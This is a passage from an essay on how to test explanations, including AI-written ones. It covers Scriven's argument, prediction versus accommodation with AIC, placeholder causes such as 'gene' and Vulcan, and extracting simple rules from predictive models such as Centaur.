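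An AI system can also be better at solving a problem than at explaining it, or the reverse. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had language models adjust the settings of compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions. The models' changes often worked although their reasons were wrong, and their success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanation. When the models adjusted the settings that control how a machine-learning program learns, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it, and their success rate was 30 points lower than their rate of correct explanation. Judging the explanations by whether the changes worked would often have given the wrong verdict in both tasks, so a tester should score the two separately.

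### Explaining what nobody could have forecast

In a 1959 article on evolutionary theory, the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that an explanation can be satisfactory even if nobody could have used it to predict the event. If a volcanic eruption buries a species' only habitat, the eruption explains why the species died out. But no biologist could have forecast the extinction from evolutionary theory, because the theory doesn't cover volcanic eruptions.

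Scriven also used the example of paresis, a disease that causes paralysis and dementia. It develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but most of them never get it. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, yet a doctor who knew about the infection should have predicted that the patient would not develop it.

This example is weaker evidence against the forecasting test than it seems, because the explanation improves forecasts given as probabilities, even though it doesn't improve yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 have untreated syphilis and that ten of those 100 develop paresis. A forecaster who must answer yes or no will say "no" for everyone, with or without the explanation, and be right 99% of the time. A forecaster who gives probabilities would say 1% for everyone without the explanation. With it, the forecaster would say 10% for the infected people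 and zero for the rest, which lowers the average log loss from 0.056 to 0.033.

Evolutionary theory similarly supports conditional predictions, for example that animals that can swim are more likely to survive if their habitat floods. A biologist can make this prediction without knowing whether a flood will happen.

Another reply to Scriven is that predictions can concern undiscovered evidence about the past. An undiscovered fossil is as good a held-out outcome for a forecaster as the result of a future experiment. For example, if four-limbed animals descended from fish, there should once have been animals with features of both. Neil Shubin, Edward Daeschler and Farish Jenkins looked for them in Arctic Canada, in rocks about 375 million years old, because that age fell between those of the known fish and the known limbed animals. In 2004 they found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with a neck and wrist-like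 bones in its fins.

The prediction may have been partly lucky, because in 2010 other researchers reported what look like footprints of four-limbed animals in Polish rocks older than the fossil. The fossil also supports common ancestry much more than it supports any account of why natural selection favoured limbs, which would need separate evidence.

*On Models, Prediction, and Scientific Roles Thereof* (2026) argues that models of the mind should not have to provide numerical predictions. A tester can instead ask only for the direction of an effect, or for one result that the model rules out. If a model can't supply either, these tests can't distinguish it from a relabelling of the phenomenon.

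### Predicting a result or fitting it afterwards

Forecasting tests count only predictions of results that the explainer has not seen. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober examined the reason for such a rule by imagining two scientists. Annie Accommodator sees all the data and then builds a theory to fit them. Penny Predictor builds hers from some of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Both theories fit all the data, so it is not obvious why anyone should trust Penny's more.

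Hitchcock and Sober answer that Annie may have overfitted, meaning that her theory follows chance variation in the data as well as the real pattern. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through any ten measurements, errors included, but it will usually miss the eleventh. Penny's success with new data is evidence that she didn't overfit.

Annie can avoid it too, by using a method that penalises complexity. One such measure is the Akaike information criterion,

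AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable quantities and L is the probability of the data according to the fitted theory. Lower scores are better. If a straight line has k = 2 and ln L = −12, its AIC is 28. A wavier curve with k = 10 and ln L = −6 fits more closely but scores 32, so the line wins. If we know that Annie worked this way, her having seen the data matters much less. Penny's advance prediction is most valuable when nobody knows how either theory came about.

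This is nearly always the situation with a language model, which may also have read the result during training. It can look like Penny when it is really Annie. If a tester uses published experiments, both the model that writes the explanation and the one that makes the forecast may do well by remembering the results. The best correction is to run a new experiment. If that is impossible, the tester can use results published after both models' training data ended, and check whether the forecasts are less accurate for these than for older results of similar difficulty.

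An explanation of a known result can still deserve credit. Since 1859, astronomers had known that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's laws imply, by about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity gives this figure. He knew the figure in advance, but his theory had no number he could adjust to reach it, so the match was strong evidence for the theory. A tester can therefore ask what the explainer was free to adjust. The writer of a prose explanation can usually adjust a great deal, including which causes to mention and which exceptions to allow, so an AI-written account of a known result seldom deserves as much credit as Einstein's.

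### Names that came before their mechanism

Before Einstein, Urbain Le Verrier had attributed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit to an unseen planet, which became known as Vulcan. The name stood for an unknown cause, but it gave astronomers something to look for near the sun, and they never found it. Le Verrier had earlier inferred another unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place. Both explanations could be tested by observation, although the one for Mercury was false.

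The word "gene" stood for an unknown cause for much longer. The botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced it in 1909 and deliberately assumed nothing about what genes were made of. Biologists could still use it with Gregor Mendel's rules to predict a great deal. Each pea plant carries two copies of a gene and passes one at random to each offspring. If one version makes seeds round, the other makes them wrinkled, and seeds with both are round, then crossing two hybrids gives about three round seeds for every wrinkled one. Someone who had seen only that cross could predict that crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled-seed plant would give equal numbers of round and wrinkled seeds.

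Genes also turned out to have positions. In 1913, Alfred Sturtevant placed six fruit-fly genes in order along a chromosome by measuring how often offspring inherited them separately. If genes A and B separate in 5% of offspring, B and C separate in 10%, and B lies between them, then A and C should separate in about 15%. Biologists did not establish that genes are made of DNA until decades later.

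The rewriting test can give the wrong result for a placeholder like this. "The seed is wrinkled because of its genes" becomes "the seed is wrinkled because of whatever it inherited that makes seeds wrinkled", which looks like relabelling. That result is fair for the sentence but not for Mendel's theory, which includes rules for how genes are passed on. The tester should rewrite the name together with those rules. The invented word "drellance" then works as well as "gene", because the same predictions about crosses follow if a plant has two drellances and passes one on at random.

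The sentence "she is musical because she has a gene for music" uses the word "gene" without any of Mendel's rules of inheritance. It doesn't indicate how many of her children should be musical or what else the gene affects. Mendel's rules made predictions that could be wrong. One rule implied that different traits pass to offspring independently, and geneticists had to revise it when they found traits that tend to be inherited together. When an AI system answers with a name for an unknown cause, the tester can ask what would strengthen or weaken that cause, what else it affects, and what result would show that it is absent.

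### Rules simpler than the predictor

A network that predicts well may contain a useful rule that nobody has put into words. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose training language models to articulate such rules. Their example is orbital mechanics. A model first learns to predict a planet's position yᵢ from its past positions xᵢ, and then states the rule behind its predictions. The rule earns

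φ = Σ(1[the rule turns xᵢ into yᵢ] − 1),

where the bracket counts as 1 if the rule reproduces the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect rule scores zero, and each miss costs a point.

A model could get a perfect score by printing all its internal numbers or a table of every answer. Pres and colleagues therefore require the explanation to be simpler than the system it explains, since otherwise it "merely restates the predictor". In Liu and colleagues' simulations, each orbit has 100 points, or 200 coordinates. A rule that uses the law of gravity needs only three numbers to reproduce all 200: the size of the ellipse, how elongated it is, and which way it points.

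Kepler's ellipses would pass this test because they are far simpler than a neural network and reproduce its predictions very well, but they don't explain why planets move as they do. The score also compares the rule with the model's predictions, which may be wrong. A tester can correct both problems by checking the rule against real outcomes, including some where an experimenter has changed a condition. Some networks may have no simple rule to find. Vafa and colleagues found a different formula for force in every sample, and Pres and colleagues expect their method to help only where a compact mechanism exists.

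Centaur helped Binz and colleagues find a simple rule for how people in an experiment chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated a first explanation, that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. A formula for this strategy had an AIC of 181.7, better than the explanations in the original study but much worse than Centaur's 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the formula got wrong. In those choices, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised formula that weighed the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability together had an AIC of 71.7.

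The new formula predicted as well as Centaur, and a person can read it. However, the researchers revised it after looking at choices from the same experiment. AIC penalises extra parameters, but it doesn't correct for choosing a formula to fit choices the researchers had already seen, so the formula still needs a test on new participants. An experimenter could also tell some of them that a different expert is now the most reliable. If the formula describes how people decide, those participants should start siding with that expert.
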